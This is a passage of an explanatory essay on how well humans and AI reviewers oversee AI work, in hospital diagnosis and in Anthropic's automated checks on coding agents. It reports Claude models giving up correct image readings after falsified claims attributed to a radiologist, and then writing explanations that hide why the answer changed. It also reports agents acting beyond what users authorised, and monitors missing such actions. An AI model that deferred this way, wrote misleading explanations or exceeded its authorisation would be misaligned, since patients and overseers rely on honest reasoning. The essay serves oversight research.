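| Correct if the physician always keeps their own | 36 | 47 |
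| AI right, physician wrong | 53 | 42 |
| AI wrong, physician right | 6 | 9 |
| Correct if the physician always sides with whoever is right | 89 | 89 |

Out of every 100 very hard cases, there are about six in which a physician could correct the AI and 53 in which the physician could replace its correct answer with a wrong one. Overriding the AI in ten randomly chosen disagreements per 100 cases would lower accuracy from 83% to about 76%. A physician who made three of the six possible corrections would still lower accuracy by rejecting more than three of the 53 correct answers. Six is probably an overestimate, because the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be harder than average for physicians too.

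A hospital that treated a high override rate as a sign of independence would be rewarding errors here. It would do better to distinguish overriding the AI from raising a doubt. A physician who could not have named a rare disease may still notice that the AI's diagnosis does not fit a laboratory result, and can ask for another test without substituting a worse answer. A false alarm then wastes time rather than causing a wrong diagnosis, so the physician can raise doubts more often.

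Physicians may also have information the AI lacks. In the simulation, the case file contained all the information available to either. In a hospital, a patient may mention a symptom to a nurse, or the physician may know that the patient stopped taking a drug last month. The Scottish mammogram readers overruled their AI mostly because of earlier images it had not taken into account. To measure this contribution, a hospital could use test cases in which the reviewer has a relevant fact that the AI lacks, and count how often that fact changes the decision when it should. A test in which both have the same file can't detect this contribution, so the weaker reviewer will appear to add nothing.

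Some decisions depend on values. An AI may be right that an operation gives the best chance of survival, but the patient may still prefer a shorter life without it. Accuracy scores don't cover that judgment or accountability. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3% of engineers gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for human-written changes. They wanted to know who would answer for the code and maintain it. Their concern is a good reason to keep a person responsible, but it isn't evidence that the person's review improves the code.

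In its comparison, Microsoft tested individual physicians, while a hospital would bring in specialists for such cases, and the simulation did not measure treatment or patients' outcomes. The company plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent ones. The study would record the first decisions of both the system and the physicians. To study how physicians review the system's answers, the researchers would also have to show them those answers and record what the physicians changed.

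### AI reviewers

If people are too slow or too inaccurate to review an AI's work, another AI could do it. In Anthropic's test, the automated check was far better than the human testers at blocking dangerous commands. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding them would have helped very little. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have blocked about 16 of those. The testers and the check tended to miss the same commands, as the radiologists and the AI did in the English chest X-ray trial.

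Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The grading covered only flagged sessions, so it did not measure harm that the safety systems overlooked.

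An AI reviewer can be as deferential as a person. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested four versions of Anthropic's Claude on 20 medical images, each with a yes-or-no question. Each version answered from the image alone, received a false finding, and answered again. The finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the model could choose to use or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

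The most advanced of the four models had answered 13 questions correctly, but it abandoned 10 of those answers after the statement attributed to the radiologist and 1 after the tool's result. The smallest model changed its answer in more than 80% of cases with either source. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the advice misled human clinicians about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a radiologist.

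The attribution may not be the cause, because the tool's result arrived as structured data that the model had requested, while the radiologist's claim arrived as ordinary text that it had not requested. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of these differences from that of the attribution. The model's resistance to the tool is also not clearly a sign of good judgment. It gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, so it may have been ignoring the tool, much as many radiologists neglect AI. The model was right on 72% of images, so it might do well to defer to a radiologist in general, but there is no way to tell how selective its deference was because the test never attributed a true finding to the radiologist.

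The models' written reasons did not reliably show why their answers had changed. When a model abandoned a correct answer, it almost never mentioned any conflict with the new finding, and usually cited the image. In one case the most advanced model first reported "no flattening to suggest hyperinflation" of the lungs, and then, after the radiologist's supposed statement, reported "hyperexpanded lungs". An auditor who read only the second explanation would take it for an independent reading. Another AI model judged the explanations, with no human check, but the contradiction in this example is clear from the quotations.

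Each model had only 13 to 18 usable cases, so the exact rates mean little. The design is still worth copying because an AI reviewer can take a sequential-reading test thousands of times at little cost. However, every copy of an AI reviewer is likely to have the same weaknesses, unlike a hospital's radiologists, who differ in what they miss.

Anthropic found that its AI reviewer performed worse on real cases when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. Hiding the agent's account of its work from the reviewer resembles hiding a diagnostic AI's answer from radiologists until they finish their first reading.

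### Known faults and unknown ones

The airport data are the strongest evidence for planted tests, because officers' scores on those tests predicted how well they found real objects. A company can also run such a test in a week, before any real fault has done damage. Anthropic's test exposed a weakness that one could only suspect from a 97% approval rate.

One objection is that reviewers may do well on faults the tester thought of and badly on the rest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this some support. An earlier version of the automated check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go, but 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two sets contained different kinds of fault, which may explain some of it.

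The 17% may be too low. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude anything that nobody noticed. Every test set omits undiscovered faults, and adjudicators can miss the same faults as the original reviewer.

A bad score is therefore more informative than a good one. Someone who approves a plainly dangerous command is unlikely to stop a subtle one, so the testers' score of 13.6% is strong evidence of weak oversight. A score of 95% would have been weaker evidence of good oversight, because the test covered only plainly dangerous commands.

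A team can estimate how well its scores hold for unfamiliar faults. When an incident or an adjudicated sample reveals a new kind of fault, the team can plant examples of it before warning the reviewers. If reviewers reject 90% of the familiar kinds but 40% of each new kind on first encounter, the 40% better predicts how they will handle the next new kind.
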